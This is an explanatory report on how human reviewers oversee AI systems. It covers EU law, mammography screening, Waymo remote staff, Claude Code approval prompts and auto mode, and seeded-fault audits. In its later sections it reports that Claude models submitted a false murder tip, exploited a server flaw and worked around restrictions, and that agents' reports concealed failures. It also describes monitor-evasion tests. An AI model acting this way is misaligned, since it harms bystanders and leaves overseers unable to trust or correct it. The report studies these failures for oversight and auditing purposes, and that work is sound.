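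Finally, the reviewer needs a named person to tell about a suspected pattern. In Gaube and colleagues' example of hiring software, two people were formally responsible for oversight, and each might leave a problem to the other. In their medical example, a radiologist who notices a pattern of errors passes it on, and a committee can then restrict the AI to certain groups of patients. The committee should tell the radiologist what it found, because feedback on earlier reports helps people learn which signs matter.

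### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for selecting job applicants. A company that supplies such a system must enable people to oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to monitor it with the aim of "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

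The organisation that uses the system has duties too. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must give the oversight role to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), adds that the organisation must monitor the system and, when there is a risk, inform others and suspend use.

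These two articles cover many of the topics in a job description but leave the details to the organisation. Article 14 doesn't define an anomaly, set a minimum time for each case, or specify what share of failures a reviewer should catch. These omissions are understandable in a law that covers uses from recruitment to border control, but they make compliance hard to judge. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that authorities can check a system's accuracy or documentation against a set standard, but effective oversight is much harder to test this way.

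Article 14 is compatible with reviewers who look only for anomalies, since it doesn't generally require a person to decide every case again. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

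None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the timetable in July 2026, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities among its reasons. Under the amended *Article 113*, Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms both dates.

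Some developers are already turning the articles into practical questions. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on hiring software built around another company's language model. They produced 488 questions for developers, including which patterns in the output they treat as signs of risk. Possible answers include repeated rejection of applicants from certain language backgrounds and a sudden change in how the software ranks people.

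The bank may not be able to answer all the questions, though. The Act only requires the language model's maker to give the bank general information about the model and its training data, and the maker can protect trade secrets. Without knowing what the training data contained, the bank can't tell its recruiters which applications are likely to differ from that data. It would have to find out by testing the software on different kinds of application.

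### A duty to make the final decision

Other rules require a person to take part without saying what that person should look for. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. One was Canada's directive on automated decisions by federal agencies. As Green describes it, the directive required "specific human intervention points" and a final decision by a human when a decision's impact was high or very high.

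The requirement that an official make the final decision doesn't specify what errors the official should look for. An official who reconsidered every case and one who signed whatever the system recommended would both satisfy it. If the system is better at routine cases, reconsidering every case is likely to make the results worse, and signing every recommendation adds nothing. The requirement also prevents the agency from letting the system decide routine cases while officials handle the exceptions.

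Green notes that, besides accuracy, people want government decisions to take account of individual circumstances, which an algorithm with fixed rules can't do. An agency that keeps a human decision-maker for this reason should say so in the job description, because listening to an applicant is a different task from looking for a faulty output.

### Green's objection and the Dagstuhl reply

Green argues that most human oversight policies make matters worse. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably correct algorithms, yet having a reviewer makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the reviewer.

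Several of Green's examples show how officials use human discretion to justify an algorithm. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider risk scores in sentencing if they used their own discretion. Allegheny County's human services department predicted "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" from its child-welfare score because workers could use their own judgment. Green acknowledges a study that gives the county some support, in which its workers investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low. But London police who checked matches from a face-recognition system thought the matches were correct three times as often as they were.

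A vague duty to spot anomalies could make the problem of blame worse. Suppose the heart-sound system misses a murmur too faint for the reviewer to hear, and the patient becomes seriously ill. In hindsight, the wrong label is obviously an anomaly, so a reviewer told to "detect anomalies" seems to have failed. If the job description contains only the clinic's five checks, the reviewer has clearly done what the clinic asked. Anyone reading it can also see, before a patient is harmed, that nobody is checking for faint murmurs.

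Gaube and colleagues' framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They accept much of Green's criticism, agreeing that human oversight can create an illusion of control and turn reviewers into scapegoats. But they argue that it can still work under certain conditions, and they count it as effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

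The reviewer must receive the relevant information in time and be able to notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a practical way to do so. The participants in the grading workshops had the answers and the sample solution, but too little time to use them and no clear idea of who was responsible for mistakes. The university would therefore have had little reason to rely on their checks or to blame them for missed errors.

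Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a form for describing an oversight role and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This exposed unclear responsibilities, such as those of the two people overseeing the hiring software. But they didn't measure whether reviewers prevented any harm, so they have not shown that meeting the conditions is enough. They also leave open what an organisation should do when effective oversight is impossible.

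Green argues that before a government agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, it should justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain approval after a public review. The agency shouldn't adopt the algorithm without enough evidence that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions.

This rule would stop an agency from using a reviewer to excuse a bad algorithm, but it could also rule out a good one. In the clinic's test, the system alone mislabelled 79 of 1,000 recordings and physicians alone mislabelled 193. If a similar rule applied to the clinic and the clinic couldn't show that reviewers catch the system's errors, it would have to return to physicians alone, which would mean 114 more wrong labels on the same recordings. A clinic that keeps the system for that reason should justify the decision by the system's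 own accuracy and not tell patients that a reviewer will catch its mistakes.

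## Review roles that have been redesigned

Some organisations have stopped asking people to check everything a system does. In Swedish breast screening, an AI score determines how many radiologists read a scan. Waymo's driverless taxis send questions to remote staff. Many programmers who use AI agents no longer approve each action but instead step in when something looks wrong. The problems these people can catch depend heavily on how cases reach them.

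### A second radiologist for high-risk scans

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. A trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested AI-supported screening, in which only one radiologist reads most scans. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

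In the AI group, a commercial system gave each scan a cancer-risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading. If every scan would otherwise have been read twice, the average fell to 1.12 readings per scan, so about one scan in eight still went to a second reader.

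The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. A screening programme that misses more cancers will usually have more interval cancers.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
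| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if it raised the interval cancer rate by less than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the arrangement passed. The trial doesn't establish that the arrangement prevents interval cancers, since a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present those counts only as a description.

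The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, though the gain came mostly from finding additional cancers. Based on the published rates, radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other, which matches the 29% increase that Lund University reports. They found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next screening, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have been found within two years. The additional cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Early treatment may well help some of the women who had them, but others may have had a cancer that would never have harmed them, and these figures can't show how many.

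The trial changed the number of readers and gave them the AI's marks at the same time, so it can't show which change raised sensitivity. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it's unclear whether the AI was better than the radiologists. Nobody measured how often the radiologists corrected the AI.

The score selects scans by their apparent risk of cancer, not by how unfamiliar they are to the system, so an image unlike anything in the training data can score 1 as easily as 10. In the mammogram test by Lewis and colleagues described earlier, a different AI model gave a low score to a cancer that 22 of 35 doctors caught. One of those doctors, picked at random, would have had a 63% chance of catching it, and two reading independently about 86%. Under a rule like MASAI's, only one doctor reads a scan that the AI wrongly scores as low-risk.

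The trial's results suggest this is a good trade overall. A programme could also add an OOD detector and give a second reading to any scan it flags, whatever the risk score. If the detector flagged 1% of scans, the radiologists' work would rise by less than 1%. MASAI did not test this, and the earlier results on medical images suggest the detector would be better at detecting a new scanner than an unusual disease.

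Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening, and Kristina Lång, who led the trial, expects more to follow. She told Lund University that it is "a rather low bar to get started", because a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing computer systems. The London study of Google's mammography AI found excess recalls, which is a reason to check the scores in each new place. Radiologists will soon notice the extra work if a new scanner raises the scores, but if it lowers them, they will have less to do and may not notice the missing second readings.

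### Remote staff who answer a car's questions

Companies that develop driverless cars have usually started with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel and takes over when necessary. This is almost exactly the monitoring job Bainbridge described, since the driver spends hours watching a car that rarely needs help. Waymo now runs taxis without safety drivers.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes a redesigned role in which a team of "fleet response" agents receives questions from the driving software in certain situations. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that such cars generally stop and request remote help when they cannot determine what to do.

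Remote staff therefore don't have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. But they learn of a problem this way only if the software detects that it might have one. If the software misreads a junction with high confidence, the car drives on without sending anyone a question.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco exposed another weakness. It affected up to 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights at major junctions, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos on social media showed Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

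The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford University (Stanford CIS) quotes Waymo's own explanation from a blog post. The software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it occasionally asks staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut caused "a concentrated spike" in requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some replies and added to the congestion.

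Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights, but an unusual number of cars met one at the same time. A small team can cope when each car needs help occasionally and for separate reasons. A power cut gives all the cars the same reason to need help at once, and the queue then grows much as it did in the earlier example of flags that arrive faster than people can read them.

The cars' default behaviour while they waited for an answer was also poor. At least three Waymo vehicles got in the way of emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a later city hearing. They delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo apologised and said that the surge in requests had slowed its responses to both remote-assistance requests and the hotline for emergency crews. So while the cars were sending requests for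 routine confirmation, people who could see a car blocking an ambulance had to wait longer to report it.

The cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote staff treat each car as a separate case, because they may miss the wider pattern.

Koopman saw no sign of a software fault in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure". That seems fair, because nobody needed a detector to find out about the power cut. Someone responsible for the whole fleet could replace a great many separate confirmations with one decision, such as telling every car to finish its trip and park. Waymo said that most trips under way were completed before the cars pulled over or returned to their depots, but many had already stopped in traffic by then.

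Within days, Waymo announced a software change, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *Waymo updates its fleet of driverless robotaxis* (2025) reports that cars would recognise a large power cut and act more "decisively", pulling over safely when necessary, so that they would not overwhelm the remote staff.

This moves some decisions from the staff back to the software. That is sensible if the staff nearly always confirmed what the car was already going to do. To check, Waymo would need to know how often the staff correctly told a car to wait, and the 7,000 successful crossings don't show that. The update prepares the cars for one kind of emergency, but an earthquake or a flood could produce the same burst of questions for a different reason. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal that the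 event shows a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

### From approving an agent's actions to interrupting it

Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, by default, it asked the user to approve each action. Mitchell and colleagues call the usual result "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention.

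Many users moved away from manual approval on their own. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

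Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. The figures fit that interpretation but don't show that oversight improved. Someone who approves every action can say no at the prompt and has little need to interrupt, so interruptions should rise once the prompts are gone. The people who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since those who disliked the tool have left. An interruption also doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a problem. The table shows the most common reasons for interrupting, which Claude assigned to a sample of 500,000 interruptions.

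| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---:|
| To add missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To change what the task required | 5% |

The largest group of reasons resembles Meehl's broken-leg case, because the user often knows something about the project that the agent doesn't. The next group is faults that a user can see without following the code. Dangerous actions aren't among the common reasons, which may mean that they are rare or that users don't notice them.

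The agent also stops to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval. When it asks, the user, like Waymo's remote staff, is depending on the software to detect when it needs help.

How long people have to watch varies widely. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user can easily follow it. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people can watch a scrolling record for that long, so users presumably do something else and then have to rely on the agent's final report. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures, and in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's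 plan accurately described what it would do.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent should need fewer interventions, but less careful supervision would also lower the count, so it doesn't show how well people were watching.

### What approval prompts caught

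In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the approval prompts with an automated check as the default for many users. The check, called auto mode, is a classifier that examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change.

Users had been approving 97% of the prompts. Most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off, and half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt.

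An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in a practice environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Once in each session, the text of an ordinary prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The automated check judged the same commands. The published figures imply these results:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
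|---|---:|---:|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the check caught 89%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The gain is small because testers approved 110 (95%) of the 116 commands the check missed. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, testers would have caught about 16 of those commands instead of six. The commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people too.

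Testers also got worse during a session. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed the same. This decline fits the research on rare targets and complacency, though the experiment doesn't separate the causes.

The testers had less to lose than real users because the code wasn't theirs, and people may be more careful with their employer's database. Anthropic also sells the product and designed the check, and its post gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the check. Those rates matter because a check that blocked everything would have caught 100%. Still, these problems can't easily explain the whole 75-point gap.

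Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the percentages describe only flagged sessions.

People questioned plans more often than single commands, and perhaps more effectively. When Claude presented plans before starting work, users rejected 39% of them. Users can judge a plan by whether it matches what they want, which they know better than the agent does. Approving a single command requires deciding whether a line of code is safe, which many users can't do quickly, and the prompt arrives while they are trying to get something else done. The difference suggests putting the human decision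 where the person has information to add. But the agent may not keep to a good plan, so someone or something still has to check its actions.

Auto mode returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, users therefore have to take over when they are out of practice and the agent is behaving oddly. The fallback will work only if users treat it as a warning and find out what went wrong, because clicking through prompts again would catch very little. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

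The check also has blind spots. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, looked for them by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The check's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Part of the second test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement wasn't limited to known examples.

Careless approval may also affect later models. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. If a developer treats a user's approval as a sign that an action was good, a model could learn from thousands of approvals given without thought.

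### A false tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

Interrupting an agent works only if somebody is watching it. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was running an automated test in which it had to invent example tasks for random web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the page's form as if it might know something about one of the killings, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

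The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police centre that vets such reports. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports. The police had not known of the tip until then, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the notice to find it.

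Anyone who read the tip and knew that a program had written it would have seen the problem at once, even without knowledge of programming or police work, because an AI model testing web pages has no information about a murder. The problem went unnoticed for ten weeks because no user was waiting for the test's result and nobody was reading along.

Choosing pages at random also made some kind of trouble likely, because a test that visits enough sites will eventually reach one where a made-up message matters. The designers could have foreseen this without predicting a murder inquiry, and they could have stopped the model from submitting any form outside a practice site.

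The tip was one of several incidents reported in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or reached data that should have required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". It says most are forms of persistence, in which the model can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

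An agent that treats a restriction as an obstacle to get past won't ask a person about it. This limits any arrangement in which the agent decides when to involve someone. Anthropic has since shut down the test, added a validation step for future ones, and turned off internet access in all its internal testing until it has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviours like these".

### Who chose the case

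Only one of these redesigned roles comes close to spotting anomalies. A user who interrupts an agent chooses when to do so and can act on anything that looks wrong, although the most common reason is to supply a missing fact or a correction. In the other three roles, software selects the cases. The second radiologist gets scans that the AI rates as likely to show cancer, Waymo's staff get junctions where the car's software has low confidence, and the user of an agent gets the questions the agent asks. The first radiologist in MASAI sees every scan and might notice a strange one, but the task is still to decide whether each woman may have cancer.

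Letting the system select cases for review saved Swedish radiologists almost half their reading, and it spares remote staff from watching cars that drive well. But it provides no check on the system's own judgment of which cases are difficult. Nobody received a question about the false tip. During the power cut, staff received plenty of questions, but each was about one car at one junction, while the anomaly was citywide.

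## Testing whether reviewers catch anything

A missed anomaly usually leaves no record, so an organisation can't count its reviewers' misses from their past work. Anthropic could count the dangerous commands its testers approved only because it had planted them. An auditor can test other review roles the same way, by placing known errors, called seeded faults, among the normal cases.

### A test for the heart-sound clinic

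For each of the reviewers' written duties, the auditor chooses a failure that the clinic can produce on purpose. For unfamiliar inputs, the auditor adds recordings from patients who are too old for the system or have mechanical valves. For implausible outputs, the auditor changes a heart rate to one that is impossible or doesn't fit the recording.

A changed circumstance affects more than one case, so each of these faults appears in a run of ten recordings from one stethoscope. In half the runs, the screen shows a stethoscope model the clinic has never tested. In the other half, a software update has filtered out the low frequencies, and nothing on the screen has changed.

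With 20 faults of each kind, the test needs 240 recordings. Over six months, these make up about 4% of the recordings reviewers see. A program stores the secret list, reveals each fault after the reviewer has responded, and keeps the result out of patients' records.

The auditor also needs to include sound cases in the test, because a reviewer who flags everything will catch every fault. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested AI models that review scientific code. The model that caught the most planted defects, 46 of 47, also rejected 40 of 69 changes that had no planted defect. But most of its objections to those 69 changes were about real weaknesses, so someone should confirm before the test that the sound cases have no faults.

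Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend testing people with and without their usual automatic checks, and scoring the checks alone on the same cases. The clinic compares its reviewers with an OOD detector for unfamiliar inputs, a simple range check for implausible outputs, and a drift test for changed circumstances. These are invented results:

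| Kind of fault | Reviewers caught | Reviewers' false alarms | Program caught | Program's false alarms | Either caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfamiliar inputs | 17 of 20 | 9 of 300 | 14 of 20 | 30 of 300 | 19 of 20 |
| Implausible outputs | 19 of 20 | 3 of 300 | 12 of 20 | 0 of 300 | 20 of 20 |
| Changed circumstances | 9 of 20 | 2 of 40 runs | 15 of 20 | 2 of 40 runs | 17 of 20 |

The reviewers caught 45 of the 60 faults, but they did poorly on changed circumstances. They were clearly useful in the first two rows, where they caught 13 of the 14 faults that the programs missed. In the last row, they caught only two of the five that the drift test missed.

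### How much 60 faults can show

A catch rate of 45 in 60 is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. The interval is much wider for a single row, where 9 catches in 20 give a range of 26% to 66%.

A perfect score leaves some doubt too. If reviewers really miss 5% of faults, the chance that they catch all 60 is

*0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6%*.

If reviewers catch 60 faults in a row, their miss rate could still be about 5%. When they catch every fault, dividing three by the number of faults gives a rough upper limit on the miss rate. To show that the rate is below 1%, they would have to catch about 300 in a row.

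Comparisons take even more faults. Suppose the clinic wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 75% and 85%, either between two teams or between two periods. The number of faults needed in each group is

*n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.80 × 0.20) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25 + 0.85 × 0.15)]² ÷ 0.10² = 250*.

At ten faults a month, each period would need to last 25 months. With 60 faults in each period, the clinic would detect this difference only about 28% of the time, though it would usually detect a fall from 75% to 50%. Checking one team against a fixed target of 85% takes fewer faults, about 115 if the team's true rate is 75%. All these figures depend on the faults being independent, so an auditor needs more faults if a few reviewers see most of them.

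Catch rates are comparable only at similar false-alarm rates. In an example from Gan and Gan, the same people catch 50% of errors when they allow themselves 5% false alarms and 79% when they allow 20%. A standard way to combine the two rates is the sensitivity index

*d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*,

where *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer with a 75% catch rate and 5% false alarms scores 2.32, and one with 90% and 20% scores 2.12. The second catches more faults but is no better at telling them from sound cases.

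That difference is too small to mean much. With 100 faults and 100 sound cases, *d′* has a standard error of about 0.25 in Gan and Gan's example. Using 400 sound cases reduces it to 0.16, and sound cases are usually easier to find than good faults.

### False weapons in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded faults for decades. In threat image projection, a program adds an X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes its introduction in the United States, where officials hoped it would also make screeners more diligent. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to Broadbent's 1964 writing on radar operators and industrial inspectors.

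*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses nearly 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. The program added an image of a weapon to 2.9% of bags. To test whether the screeners' scores were valid, the study compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

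Screeners who did better on projected weapons also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% higher odds of finding a real item. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected ones, so the scores are better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real weapons get through.

About 100 images per screener were enough for a rough comparison, with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 images. The number needed rose over the four years as more screeners approached a perfect score. They may have improved or learned to recognise the images. The data included no usable false-alarm rate, partly because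 screeners stop many bags for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid.

Reviewers may recognize planted test cases because they look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged that about a third showed a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Weapons projected onto loose items in a tray had such problems 65% of the time, compared with 8% for those projected into bags. A screener who learns to spot badly placed pictures will score well without getting better at finding weapons. The clinic can reduce this risk by asking someone outside the test to pick out the seeded recordings, then replacing any that look artificial.

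A test plan by Maguire and Dunn applies threat image projection to screeners who decide whether bags flagged by an automatic explosives detector are harmless or real threats. Their role is closer to that of a reviewer who sees only flagged cases.

### Seeded faults in the review of AI

AI companies have begun to plant faults to test their automated monitors. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that nobody has run or made public such a test of the staff who read what the monitors flag. Each week at Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work, other AI systems filter and summarise them, and people read about 50.

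Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as code with a hidden back door, throughout the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. Testing the whole chain matters because staff could recognise every flaw they read while almost none of the flaws reach them. The proposal has a precedent in American clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. Pistillo and colleagues warn that these tests probably overstate real performance, since people behave differently when they suspect a test.

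In medicine, researchers have seeded errors among AI suggestions to test the people who review them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Wrong suggestions were common in this experiment, so they were probably easier to catch than rare ones would be.

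### What simpler indicators show

Most organisations already have records of overrides, agreement and review times. These can reveal that a review isn't working, but good figures don't prove that reviewers are catching anything.

If a reviewer has seen enough cases and never overrides a system known to err, they are not catching its errors. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 50 cases contain no errors. 500 cases will probably contain about ten, and a reviewer who never overrides has let them all through. If a reviewer can only hold cases, the auditor should count holds instead. Frequent overrides don't prove that a reviewer is accurate, as the bail judges showed.

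High agreement between reviewers and the system is also ambiguous. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) points out that reviewers may approve most outputs because the model is good or because the review is only a formality. *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (Data Protection Report, 2019) describes the view of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, that the law may treat decisions as fully automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

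It helps to measure reviewers' agreement with right and wrong outputs separately. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) did this with 46 physicians who answered questions alone and then with an AI system's advice. When the advice had a supporting citation, the physicians agreed with it more often whether it was right or wrong. Their rate of adopting correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, and their rate of resisting wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%.

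Review time can show that a reviewer did not check everything. Someone who closes a 15-second recording after four seconds has not listened to all of it, although they may have checked the patient's age. A long review time is weaker evidence that the reviewer paid attention. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their coding experiment, and one said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the user mostly replied "yes", "no" or "fix this".

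Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, combines several such measures in a table of conditions for competent review of AI-written software, shortened here:

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Competence | Unaided catch rate on seeded faults |
| Enough time | Median review time against time available; length of queue |
| Enough information | Missing fields in decision records |
| Judgment before seeing the system's answer | Share of decisions with an earlier judgment on record; disagreement rate |
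| Vigilance | Catch rate on seeded faults over time; override rate against the system's error rate |
| Independence from the system's builders | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest |
| Power to stop the system | Time taken to stop it in drills |

Only the seeded-fault scores directly measure whether reviewers catch anything. The other indicators are more useful for explaining a bad score, for example by showing that the queue was too long. Ghanem reports no experiment, so we don't know how well meeting the conditions predicts a good catch rate. Ghanem also requires a competent reviewer to be able to do the task unaided, which is too strict for someone who only spots exceptions.

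### Faults that nobody thought of

The main weakness of seeded faults is that testers can plant only failures they can imagine. These faults may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. When Litvak first planted errors in psychology papers, the AI systems found them so easily that the test was useless, and Litvak had to write subtler ones. A 75% catch rate therefore depends on the tester's choices as well as the reviewers' skill.

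Past incidents are a good source of faults for testing reviewers because they surprised someone at the time. An auditor could give reviewers the record of the test in which Claude sent a false murder tip, without saying how it ended. But reviewers may remember a well-known incident, and auditors can't replay incidents that went unnoticed.

Outsiders may think of failures that the organisation's own staff would not. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* explains that the company creates and manages the projected images for cabin baggage in Britain. The clinic could ask outsiders to devise faults without showing them its list of duties, then report the results separately. If reviewers catch 90% of the faults on their list and 30% of the others, the second figure is the better guide to how they would handle an unexpected fault. Ghanem recommends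 keeping such test sets secret and changing them regularly.

The clinic can also compare how often reviewers miss seeded faults and real ones. Suppose ultrasound scans of a random sample of patients later reveal 40 real failures of the kinds on the reviewers' list, and the reviewers missed 20 of them. Their miss rate is 50% for real failures and 25% for seeded ones. Ghanem proposes using the ratio of these two rates, here 2, to measure whether a reviewer and a system tend to fail on the same cases. A ratio well above 1 means either that the reviewer and system do tend to fail together or that the seeded faults were too easy, and in both cases the test has overstated what the reviewers catch.

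### After a failed test

A low score doesn't show what went wrong. The auditor has to find out whether the missed faults reached a reviewer, whether the reviewer looked at the relevant part, and whether they recognised the problem and could act on it. When Lijo let an AI reviewer look up only one figure in each brief, it caught a third of the seeded errors, but it caught all of them when allowed nine lookups. The reviewer needed more lookups, and training it to recognise errors would not have helped.

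The clinic's reviewers caught nine of the 20 changed circumstances. Suppose eight of the nine were runs in which the screen showed an untested stethoscope, and only one was a run with filtered sound. The clinic should then have reviewers keep checking the stethoscope model but stop checking for filtered sound. It can use the drift test to detect filtered sound instead, as long as somebody is responsible for investigating the alarms.

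If the misses come mostly late in a session or on days with a long queue, the clinic should shorten sessions or give each reviewer fewer recordings. Retraining makes sense only where a good reviewer could have caught the fault. European airport screeners who score too low at detecting projected weapons must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

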